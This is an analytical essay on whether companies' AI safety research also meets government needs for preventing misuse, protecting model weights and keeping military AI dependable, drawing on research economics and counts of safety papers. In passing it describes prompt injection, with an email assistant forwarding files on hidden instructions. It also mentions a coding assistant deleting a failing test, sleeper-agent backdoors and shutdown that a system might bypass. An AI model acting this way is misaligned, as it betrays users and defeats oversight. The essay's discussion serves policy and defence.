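# Does civilian AI safety research meet security and misuse needs?

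## What is the spillover argument, and which needs is it meant to cover?

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and avoid causing harm. Companies that build and sell AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of the applied work, chiefly to make products that customers and the public can rely on. Governments also want to keep criminals and hostile states from using AI in attacks, stop spies from copying the most capable models, and give soldiers and intelligence analysts systems that keep working when an enemy tries to disrupt them. The spillover argument is that the companies' research will meet these needs too, even though it isn't aimed at them. Economists use "spillover" to mean a benefit of research that reaches people who neither paid for the work nor set its aims.

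In practice the dispute is about whether governments should pay for safety research of their own. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) say that the US government must, in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, an opinion article published in The Wall Street Journal on 1 December 2025. Judd Rosenblatt is chief executive of AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, and Cameron Berg is a research director there. They complain that private labs "optimize for commercial performance" and leave critical security problems unsolved because solving them has no commercial importance. They write that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI labs, with no comparable investment in making the systems steerable and secure. They say the missing pieces include objectives that stay stable over long operations, reasoning that an operator can inspect, and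 shutdown procedures that a system cannot bypass. They also want a way to remove "sleeper agents", harmful behaviours that lie dormant in a model until triggered. They argue that the government should fund this work directly, as it once funded cryptography and semiconductor security, and require it in major defence contracts.

The spillover argument is that safety, security and commercial value largely coincide. Banks and armies both want models that follow their instructions, resist manipulation and do not leak confidential data. A company that sells to banks therefore already has a reason to build the kind of model an army wants.

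### Safety, security, misuse and alignment

Civilian safety research is work on making AI systems safe, done for commercial or public purposes rather than for a defence or intelligence customer. One example is training an airline's chatbot to stop inventing refund rules.

Much of that work aims to prevent accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended, such as a driver-assistance system misreading the road and hitting a pedestrian. In *Thoughts on AI safety* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has since joined OpenAI, calls this branch "assurance", or quality control. Engineers write down what a system must do and then check that it does it.

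Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write messages that seem to come from the victim's bank. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) define it as using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find harmful. One of their cases is a fake audio clip that surfaced in the last days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when parties were supposed to keep silent in the media. In the clip, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. He denied that it was genuine and went on to lose, but whether the clip decided the result is still debated.

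AI security means protecting AI systems, their weights and their training data from theft, sabotage and manipulation. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Everyday security failures can also happen without theft. For example, an email assistant may open a message in which a stranger has hidden instructions, and follow them by forwarding the owner's files.

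Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and operators intend. For example, a programmer who asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass wants it to fix the fault, but a poorly aligned assistant may delete the test instead. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), similarly defines alignment as steering advanced systems so that they reliably act as people intend.

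The term "AI safety" commonly covers alignment, misuse and theft, which makes the spillover argument look easier to make than it is. Success at alignment can leave the risks of misuse and theft unchanged. In his June 2025 essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak counts alignment as technically solved once AI systems follow the intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they do, but he adds that such systems might still carry out harmful instructions. If a hostile state obtained the weights of such a model, the model would follow that state's instructions.

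### Three security needs

An adversary is a person, group or state that deliberately tries to make a system fail or use it for harm. Governments face adversaries of AI systems in three places, and each requires different work.

1. Stopping malicious people from using AI for harm. The adversary is a user, perhaps a paying one, and the model may be working exactly as its developer designed it. The task is to recognise a harmful purpose and deny help with it, or to catch the person afterwards.
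2. Protecting models, weights and training data from theft and sabotage. The adversary is a hacker, a spy or a disloyal employee. Rosenblatt and Berg point to Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, Chinese hacking campaigns against American telephone networks and critical infrastructure, as a sign of who might try. The threat has also reached AI companies from inside: Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested.
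3. Making AI dependable for military and intelligence users under attack. The adversary is an opposing force that feeds the system false data, hides from its sensors or hunts for inputs that confuse it. AI Forge, a programme of the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, has this need in view when it calls, in the words of *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, for AI that is "secure in contested environments".

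Stopping misuse, securing military systems and protecting model weights are different tasks, and a method can succeed completely at one while contributing nothing to another. To stop misuse, a developer has to treat its own users with suspicion. For a military system, the user is the person to protect, and the danger comes from what the system sees and reads. Protecting weights has little to do with how a model behaves; much of it consists of locking rooms, vetting staff and securing computers.

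### The argument in a strong and a weak form

Set out in steps, the spillover argument runs as follows.

1. Companies have commercial reasons to make their AI systems safe, because customers and the public turn away from systems that fail or cause harm.
2. The research that companies do for those reasons yields general properties: models that follow instructions, behave predictably, refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation.
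3. Those same properties stop malicious users, frustrate thieves and saboteurs, and keep military systems dependable under attack.
4. Market pressure brings about enough of this research, and soon enough.

In its strong form, the argument is that civilian safety research will meet all three needs, so governments need little or no research dedicated to them. The weak form drops the fourth premise and weakens the third. Its conclusion is only that civilian research provides a useful base, which makes dedicated work cheaper and faster than starting from nothing. The weak form is compatible with everything Rosenblatt and Berg propose, most of which would be wasteful if the strong form were true.

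The argument is most likely to fail at its third premise, which combines three claims about three kinds of adversary. If the premise fails for stolen weights, so does the strong form of the argument, even if the premise holds in other cases.

The strong form is more often assumed than argued for. A defence ministry that buys commercial models and funds no safety research acts as if it were true, even if nobody there has argued for it. The closest published statements do not go as far. Barak considers a similar argument in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) and rejects it, mainly because he thinks there is too little time. The argument is that safety is one more capability, which will improve as developers put more resources into AI, and that people will pay for it as AI enters more critical uses, so one might expect it to "take care of itself". He grants that there is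 some truth in this, since an AI system that acts on its own is of little use unless it is safe. But commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, took fifty years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and he does not think AI developers have fifty years. They also lack anything as simple to count as a safe landing. His comparison is, if anything, generous to the market, because an airline's accident record mostly reflects weather, machinery and human error, not adversaries who study its defences and change tactics.

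A forum post titled *Alignment will happen by default* comes close to the strong form of the spillover argument, but only for alignment. Its evidence is about how models behave. For example, models that cheat on a task tend to admit it when asked, and the post's author expects that companies now use models to watch for cheating. This evidence bears on whether a model will turn against its operators, but it gives no reason to expect that a spy will fail to copy the weights.

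Boulanin and colleagues take a broader view of the dangers that civilian AI poses to international security. They think developers could prevent or reduce most of these dangers by systematically looking for harmful uses of their work and guarding against them, but they do not think developers will do so unprompted. Small and medium-sized companies told them that concerns about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, were rarely a top priority. They conclude that self-governance will not be enough and that governments must step in.

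### The case for expecting spillover

The best evidence for the argument is the history of one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind looked for a way to give a learning system a goal too complex to write down as a formula. They had people say which of two short stretches of the system's behaviour they preferred, and the system learned its goal from those choices. It learned Atari games and simulated robot movements even though people judged less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it some new behaviours.

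Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3, a large language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People ranked the model's answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train it further by reinforcement learning, calling the result InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The new models were also more truthful, produced less toxic text, and lost little performance on standard language tests.

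This was valuable to companies because a model a hundredth of the size costs far less to run. Rosenblatt makes the method his central example in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an AE Studio essay from February 2025. He writes that the leading labs all use it or a variant because competition requires it, whether or not they care about alignment. He offers it as an answer to people who speak of an "alignment tax", the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model better behaved. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already measured that tax, and found that alignment methods tended to undo the effect of larger model size on toxic output.

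Rosenblatt's account slightly simplifies the history. He says that the method's inventors wanted to make models less toxic and dangerous, whereas Christiano and colleagues wrote of communicating complex goals and cutting the cost of human oversight. Usefulness was part of the project from the start, which makes it a favourable case for the spillover argument. Companies took up an idea from alignment research because it turned out to have commercial value. That supports the first premise, that safety work can be profitable. It does not establish the third, that what companies build for paying customers will also hold off an attacker, because people who rank two answers by quality are not trying to break the model.

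The same limit applies to the ten further papers that Rosenblatt lists as cases of alignment improving performance. As he describes them, none measures what happens when somebody attacks the system. In one, evaluators preferred feedback from a critic model with only 7 billion parameters to feedback from much larger models. In another, training a model to criticise wrong solutions improved its mathematics with about 50,000 examples and roughly an hour of training. Three of the ten are about mathematical reasoning. A few, such as a technique for having a model refine its own answers to planning problems, count as alignment research only if the term is defined broadly. A commenter on *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, another version of the essay, warned that companies might collect subsidies meant for alignment by relabelling ordinary product work.

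A second argument for spillover is that safety research should be done alongside model development. In the discussion below *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, one commenter proposed that the US Department of Defense run its own alignment research. The commenter reasoned that companies cannot use the same money and computing power for both safety and capability, so pressing them to spend more on safety only makes them hostile. Public research would add to the total without taking resources from them. The reply agreed that government work would be useful but disputed this reasoning. It said that safety and capability often improve together, so the trade-off is less strict than the commenter supposed. It also argued that safety researchers should work beside the people who build the models, because experience with software security shows that safety is hard to add to a finished product.

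That is a serious objection to a defence laboratory that receives finished models from outside and tries to repair them. It shows where much of the work has to happen, but the history of software security suggests that companies won't do enough of it unasked. In the same discussion, Barak recalls that many software firms long did the minimum to avoid looking obviously insecure, and that Microsoft made security its highest priority, in a 2002 memo from Bill Gates, only after huge scandals.

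Barak's more recent assessment gives the argument qualified support. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable. He also lists adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working as intended while under attack, among the unsolved problems, and says that AI is still far from the reliability and security that high-stakes uses require. The graphs are sketches of his intuitions, not plots of data, but he works on alignment at a leading company, and the weakness he identifies is in the area where the security needs lie.

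### How alignment can pay and still go unfunded

AE Studio argues both that alignment makes better products and that the market neglects it. In the newspaper article, Rosenblatt and Berg write that whoever solves alignment will build more capable systems and win the race, and a few paragraphs later that the neglected problems lack commercial importance. If both claims were true of the same problem, companies would be passing up an obvious profit.

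Both claims can be true of different problems. Human feedback improved answers that every customer could see, and the improvement arrived with the next release. But in ordinary use, a shutdown procedure that works even after an intruder has tampered with the model looks the same as one that doesn't. Buyers can't tell them apart in a demonstration, so the developer that paid for the better one sees little benefit from it until somebody attacks. Barak made the general point on Windows on Theory in 2023 that safety sometimes matches the economic incentives of whoever controls a model, is sometimes unrelated to them, and sometimes conflicts with them. In his 2025 essay he adds that even measuring rare, severe risks takes a large investment, which companies in a hurry to be first to market are unlikely to make.

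The twin version of Rosenblatt's essay compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. In many places people now buy solar panels because of their price, but the essay credits deliberate research and public policy with lowering it. On that analogy, a line of alignment research could eventually be profitable and still need years of public money first. This supports the weak form of the spillover argument and counts against the strong form.

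AE Studio has a stake in the answer because more public spending on neglected alignment research would be good for its business. Its website describes its alignment work as "Built for government. Ready to contract", and it advertises that three US government marketplaces, including DARPA's, have assessed it as eligible for contracts. This stake is a reason to ask for evidence that each problem is neglected, and that evidence is likely to differ across the three needs.

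A company loses something valuable if its model weights are stolen, so it has a direct interest in guarding them. But that interest extends only to what the weights are worth to the company, which may be much less than the harm the theft would do to the country. Misuse exposes a developer to lawsuits and damages its reputation, but the victims bear the rest of the harm. Few civilian customers would pay for AI that stays dependable under military attack, but the government is a customer for it and can create the demand. Rosenblatt and Berg's proposal to write alignment research into defence contracts would do that by making a company's revenue depend on work its other customers have no reason to request.

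## What must be true for civilian research to transfer?

Research transfers when a method a company developed for its ordinary customers also protects someone facing an adversary. The spillover argument relies on six assumptions about how that happens, and a single false one can prevent the transfer.

An invented case illustrates what transfer requires. A company sells an AI assistant that reads documents, mostly to banks. It trains the assistant to ignore commands that strangers hide in the text, because a bank doesn't want a doctored invoice to redirect a payment. An intelligence agency wants to use the same method on files captured from a hostile state, which may have hidden commands in them to target the agency.

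1. The civilian and the security problem are technically the same. Here they nearly are. The assumption would fail if the agency wanted help with radar readings, where an enemy deceives the system with false echoes and not with text.
2. The company gains enough from solving the problem. This fails if banks would rather refund the occasional victim than pay more for a safer assistant.
3. The company solves the problem to the standard that the harder use demands. A bank might be content if one hidden command in a thousand works. A hostile state that plants 10,000 of them could then expect about ten successes, and it may need only one.
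4. The result reaches those who need it. This fails if the company keeps its method secret, or if the agency has nobody who can apply it.
5. The result arrives in time. It doesn't if the agency needs two years to approve new software and the files come next month.
6. The adversary has to face the protected system. If analysts in a hurry paste the files into another assistant that lacks the protection, the defence never comes into play.

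Whether two problems match and how good a solution must be are largely technical questions. Economists' work on what companies gain from research is also relevant to whether the results reach anyone else.

### How much research companies do, and on what

A company that maximizes profit spends on research until an extra dollar of spending brings in only a dollar of revenue. It doesn't count the value of the research to other people. Suppose a project would cost $10 million, earn the company $6 million and save other people $20 million. Society would gain, but the company would lose $4 million, so it has no reason to start.

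Around 1960, two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, explained why research so often has this problem. One of them, Richard Nelson, published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. Albuquerque (2008) summarises his argument in *Apresentação*, the introduction to a Brazilian reprint. Private companies left to themselves would do too little basic research, because its results are unpredictable and much of their value goes to others. Nelson added that a company may see strong demand for an invention and still be right not to pursue it, because given existing science the work would cost more than it could earn. An AI company could be in that position if a military customer were willing to pay for a model that withstands a determined attacker, but nobody knew how to build one. The company would then have reason to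 wait until somebody else had done the science.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research in a market economy. First, research is risky, and a company can't insure itself against failure, because a payment for failing would weaken its reason to succeed. Second, rivals benefit from a discovery without paying, because using it tends to reveal it and staff who change jobs take it with them. Third, a discovery can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost, so any price excludes some people who could have benefited. Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research.

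The spillover argument has a problem, because a company profits from a discovery by stopping others from using it freely. The leaks that benefit other people also weaken the company's reason to do the research. Selling the result to a government only partly solves this, because buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay. Arrow thought that buyers might go by the average value of similar past purchases. A defence ministry that bought safety methods this way would overpay for weak ones and turn down some of the best.

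Competition also affects how much a company gains from making its product safer. In Arrow's model of an invention that lowers production costs, a monopolist gains only the increase in its profit. If its profit rises from $100 million to $130 million, it gains $30 million. An independent inventor who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry could collect the full $130 million if the cost saving was large enough. By analogy, an AI company whose customers can't easily leave has less to gain from a safer product than one that could use it to win its rivals' customers.

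Profit affects what companies work on as well as how much they do. Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the literature, that demand and cost together shape the direction of inventive effort. He explained the invention of the car by Americans' move to cities, which made something like a car more valuable, and by advances in metallurgy and engines, which made it easier to invent. He also thought chance played a large part, so a company may find something useful for security without looking for it.

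Too little research and research on the wrong problem call for different remedies. The company in the invented case might spend $2 million on hidden commands when $5 million would be justified, counting the benefit to others. A general subsidy for research would help close that gap. But banks don't operate radar, so the company will spend nothing on false echoes, and a general subsidy will mostly buy more work on documents. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name direct subsidies and stronger property rights as the US government's two basic tools. Stronger property rights increase the reward for work that customers will already pay for, so they do nothing for a problem that has no paying customer. A subsidy can help with such a problem if the government specifies it.

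Governments can also choose badly. In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, his RAND colleague Charles Hitch described how the Air Force had come to choose new aircraft from drawings. Companies made optimistic estimates, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic. According to Albuquerque, Nelson ended his article on basic research with the worry that Defense Department policies might be drawing universities and scientists away from it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, acknowledged serious theoretical objections to public funding but found that the evidence supported the general presumption that markets alone do too little.

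In 1959, Nelson assumed that basic research goes on with little thought of practical use, but he later changed his mind. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) wrote that most modern science is in fields with a practical purpose, such as computer science and the study of cancer. This helps the spillover argument, because it means research can start from a commercial problem and still produce knowledge that is useful elsewhere. But others have to be free to use that knowledge, and Nelson complained that some patent holders had recently used their rights to keep competing researchers out.

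### Which customers pay for safety

A company's gain from solving a security problem depends on who its customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares four markets for AI. The fourth, "internal use", covers companies that keep a model for themselves, for example to write the next model's code or to pick stocks. Gertz and Kilcrease wrote the paper after dozens of confidential interviews with people in companies, government and civil society. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work, supported it.

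| Market | Why there is demand for safety and security | Where the demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Businesses are cautious, have regulations to obey and may face lawsuits. Their IT departments watch for odd behaviour. | Buyers struggle to compare products, so they may buy riskier AI than they want, or none. |
| Consumer | People worry about breaches of their own data. | They seldom take account of wider harm, such as weaker cybersecurity for everyone. |
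| Government | Military users need reliable systems, and governments bear more of the cost of a catastrophe. | Governments may press companies to loosen safeguards, the issue in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. |
| Internal use | Few people have access, which limits misuse. | Outsiders can't inspect the system, and the company may skimp on safeguards for a model it doesn't plan to release. |

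People in the AI industry generally expect business customers to become their largest source of revenue, and Anthropic already earns most of its money from them. Gertz and Kilcrease think this could start a race among AI companies to show that their models are reliable and easy to understand. They make the weak form of the argument, expecting "imperfect but nonetheless positive spillover benefits" for national security.

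How far the benefits fall short depends on what businesses pay to avoid. A bank wants an assistant that does not harm the bank. It gains almost nothing when the seller refuses to help a stranger design a weapon, and the same safeguard may block the bank's own harmless questions. Demand from businesses should therefore do more for reliability and resistance to hidden commands than for preventing misuse by the seller's other customers. It should also provide some protection against theft, because the bank wants the seller's computers to keep its data secure, and some of that security will also protect the model's weights.

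Even a business that wants a safe AI product may not be able to identify one. AI companies publish model cards, which describe a new model and its tests, but they follow no common standard and write mainly for developers. Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch write mainly for researchers. Neither source gives a firm much help in comparing the risks of two products in its own business. Some large insurers have also struggled to quantify the risks, and they have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies. The difficulty resembles Arrow's problem with the sale of information, which is that buyers cannot judge what information is worth before they have it.

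Gertz and Kilcrease map incentives and plausible scenarios, but they do not measure how much more any customer would pay for a safer model. Their four markets also overlap because the leading companies sell to all of them, so a safeguard that a government demands and pays for may also reach consumers who use the same model.

### What publication does for each side

A result that stays inside one company protects only the users of that company's products. Publishing it lets others use it, including adversaries. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, an early text-writing model whose full version OpenAI withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics thought withholding it was pointless, and two master's students at Brown University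 built and published their own version to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

How much a published finding helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered it anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. A leading state's intelligence service may be above that zone and an amateur fraudster below it. The form of publication also matters, because an amateur who can't follow a scientific paper may still be able to run a finished program. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable adversaries, since many others have less talent and computing power.

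Defenders, too, may already know the finding or be unable to use it. Their gain also depends on how many people will look for a fix, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. For flaws in ordinary software, these factors tend to favour publication. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Nuclear engineering is at the opposite extreme, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

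Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed their optimism about openness from computer security, where it fits better. AI can often do harm by exploiting people's habits, which are harder to fix than code. For example, people take a familiar voice as proof of identity, and criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

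Defensive research can be misused. For example, an attacker can learn how to avoid a detection system by studying its design. Researchers built Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it, and used the detector to screen the model's own articles. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the researchers trained the detector on many of them.

The spillover argument therefore faces a dilemma. Other companies and government agencies can't adopt a safeguard if the company that developed it keeps its workings secret, but publishing them helps adversaries look for a way around it. How serious this is depends on the safeguard. A better method for protecting passwords may work just as well when everybody knows it, while a list of the phrases that a filter blocks is nearly worthless once it is public.

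Shevlane and Dafoe suggest options between silence and full publication. Researchers can release an idea without the code or the trained model, put extra effort into tools for defenders, or share some results only with other scientists. A company could also brief a defence ministry in private. But somebody has to arrange the briefing, vet the people who attend and pay staff who can apply what they learn. On the strong form of the argument, governments can do without dedicated work of this kind.

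### Slow fixes and easier targets

A solution can come too late, and how fast it spreads depends on what has to change. A company can repair its website once and protect every visitor immediately, but fixing locks takes longer. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master key, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

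How quickly an AI system can be fixed depends on where it runs. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add a new filter for all its customers at once. A copy installed on a navy ship without an internet connection keeps running without the filter until someone brings the update aboard. Civilian researchers may also start too late. A company can reasonably wait to study an attack until it costs its customers money, but an army may first meet a new attack during a war.

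Even a prompt and excellent safeguard is useless if the adversary can avoid it. Safeguards are at each company's discretion, as Gertz and Kilcrease point out, and users with enough technical skill can remove them from open-weight models. If nine companies out of ten stop helping fraudsters, the fraudsters can move to the tenth, provided that its model is good enough for their purpose. Protection against misuse therefore depends on the least protected model that is good enough. Research that improves safeguards at the other nine companies will mainly stop careless or lazy fraudsters.

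This assumption is safer for military systems, because an enemy who wants to blind an army's drones has to target the ones the army flies. Theft falls between the two cases, because a spy can pick the company with the weakest security, but only among the few whose models are worth stealing. Once he has the weights, he can run the model without the company's filters.

### An invented calculation

Suppose companies spend $100 million on safety research. All the figures here are invented to show how the losses add up.

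- 30% of the research, or $30 million, concerns problems that civilian and security users share.
- Half of that, or $15 million, leads to results that become available to those who need them.
- 40% of that, or $6 million, leads to methods that still work after somebody has adapted them to face an attacker.

The weak form of the argument is attractive because the government has paid nothing for this $6 million of useful work. The strong form requires $6 million to be enough. If the country needed $50 million of such work, companies would have to spend more than $830 million at the same rates to supply it. A programme that studied only the security problem, shared everything with the people who needed it and saw 60% of its methods survive attack would produce the same $6 million of useful work for $10 million. Spending is only a rough measure of research, since an inexpensive idea can be worth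 more than many expensive ones.

That calculation averages over many projects, but a single result protects somebody only if all the assumptions hold. If the result addresses a shared problem, five assumptions remain. If each has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The result would probably fail to transfer, even though each assumption is likely to hold.

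The assumptions are unlikely to be independent, because some customers resemble a defence ministry in several ways at once. A bank under attack from skilled online thieves will pay more for protection, insist on a higher standard and want it sooner. Suppose half of all results come from markets like that, where each of the five assumptions has a 95% chance of holding, and half from markets where each has a 65% chance. Each assumption's average chance is still 80%, but all five hold for 77% of the results from the first group and 12% from the second, or 44% overall. If the five always held or failed together, the figure would be 80%.

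The assumptions can also conflict. Publishing a method makes it more likely to reach defenders but less likely to keep working once attackers read about it. If each of the five assumptions holds for 80% of results, the share that transfers could be anywhere from zero, if each assumption fails for a different fifth of the results, to 80%, if they all fail for the same fifth. Defences against hidden commands, which banks and intelligence agencies both need, are probably towards the upper end. A filter meant to stop people from designing weapons is probably much lower, because few customers would pay for it and an adversary may be able to use another model.

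## What do AI companies' safety teams work on?

Published papers are the most easily checked evidence of which safety problems companies study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and that could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They put each paper in the one category that fitted best, judging mainly by title and abstract. Because companies don't publish all their work, the researchers also assessed how each kind of research could benefit a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful.

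| Kind of research | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 | Models become more helpful and less likely to offend. |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers | 19 | It attracts skilled staff and may lead to better models. |
| Robustness: keeping up performance on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use AI where failures are costly. |
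| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Regulators increasingly want them, but companies gain from tests that are easy to pass. |
| Power-seeking tendencies: whether systems gather resources or influence that nobody asked them to | 3 | Curbing such behaviour could make systems less useful. |
| Honest AI: getting systems to report what they believe and how they reasoned | 3 | Answers become more dependable. |
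| Safety by design: alternatives to today's AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 | Any benefit is far off. |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Privacy law creates demand for similar methods. |
| Model organisms of misalignment: building simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | Findings could alarm the public or add to legal liability. |
| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm when several AI systems interact | 0 | Systems that cooperate well are useful, but blame for a failure is hard to assign. |
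| Control: preventing damage by a model that may have aims its developer doesn't want | 0 | Companies could use models that they don't fully trust. |

The top two categories, human feedback and interpretability, contain 50 of the 80 papers. Human feedback is the method behind InstructGPT, and customers notice the improvement at once. Commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for interpretability research, because few customers see its results. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. That complicates the first premise of the spillover argument, that commercial interest produces the research. If some of the research comes from staff members' convictions, it could shrink when they leave or competition gets tougher.

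Robustness and unlearning are the areas most directly relevant to adversaries, and together they account for 12 papers, or 15%. That figure may be too high, because robustness research also covers surprises that nobody intended, such as a driverless car meeting a stop sign of an unfamiliar colour. It could also be too low, because some of the work on human feedback teaches models to refuse requests for help with crime, and a paper that served both purposes could go into only one category.

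Companies have also done more work in the two empty categories than the search found. DeepMind had studied how AI systems cooperate, and had built a set of tests called Melting Pot, but the search missed this research because the titles lacked the search terms or the first author worked elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. By 2026 leading developers were using AI systems to supervise other AI systems internally, a technique that control researchers had proposed. Delaney and colleagues expected much less growth in multi-agent safety, safety by design and model organisms, and thought these might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities.

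Delaney and colleagues excluded research on making models harder to steal, which is one of the three security needs. The absence of papers on theft from their count is therefore not evidence of how hard companies are working to prevent it. The count also excluded research on correcting systems already in use and on using AI to defend computer networks.

### A wider count

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period and more institutions in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Universities produced 795 of these and companies produced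 383, or about a third.

In this count, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), after an adjustment for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution. Other researchers also cite the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than that of any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues object to the choice of subjects. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where AI already causes harm or legal trouble, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After the same adjustment, only 67 company papers matched. That is 4% of all 1,527 papers the companies published on generative AI, not just those on safety. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, or 217 papers.

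Most of these areas concern ordinary customers and the public, so the 4% is weak evidence about security. Misinformation is the area closest to misuse, and its search terms included spam and phishing. That search found eight company papers and 53 from universities. The count for moderation and filtering is more relevant to misuse. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with these topics, although companies widely use filters to stop people from getting harmful help.

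The database has gaps. It appears to lack even the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, and keyword searches will miss papers that use other terms. Strauss and colleagues are also arguing for a change in policy, since they want companies to give outside researchers access to records of how the companies' systems behave in use. They think companies concentrate on alignment and testing partly because of commercial incentives and partly because of a belief, common among AI safety researchers, that the model itself could become a catastrophic danger. Commercial incentives may explain only part of what companies study, as with interpretability at Anthropic.

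### What security specialists want studied

A list of needs gives these counts something to stand against. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies, contributed to a list of research priorities drawn up around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. For misuse in cyberattacks, the list calls for:

- better accounts of how attackers might use AI, and harder tests of models' hacking ability
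- tools that help defenders more than attackers, and faster repair of software flaws, including those in critical infrastructure
- monitoring of groups of AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, to catch coordinated misuse
- tests of what openly released models could do if somebody retrained them for harm
- shared reports of serious incidents.

Companies have reason to test models' hacking ability, because regulators ask for evaluations and developers want to know what a model can do before they sell it. The other items lack these incentives. Monitoring groups of agents is part of multi-agent safety, where Delaney and colleagues found no papers. A company that keeps its weights private has little reason to study what happens when outsiders retrain a model. Software repair and incident reports protect everyone who uses the software, most of whom are not the AI company's customers.

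For biological and chemical weapons, the Singapore list includes studies of "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and agreed limits on acceptable risk. It also includes shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, unlearning that survives later retraining, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Two papers in the 2022–24 count were on unlearning. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which unlearning reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to chance, with little loss on ordinary tests. The Singapore list sets a higher standard, because the knowledge must stay out even when an adversary has the weights and tries to put it back. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can often rely on a filter instead. DNA screening is a job for the firms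 that make DNA and the governments that regulate them.

This comparison is limited because the count ended almost two years before the Singapore meeting, and companies may since have started working on problems they had ignored. More research also wouldn't solve everything on the list. Its authors think developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed, and they ask for stronger incentives to use them.

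### Unpublished defences and published attacks

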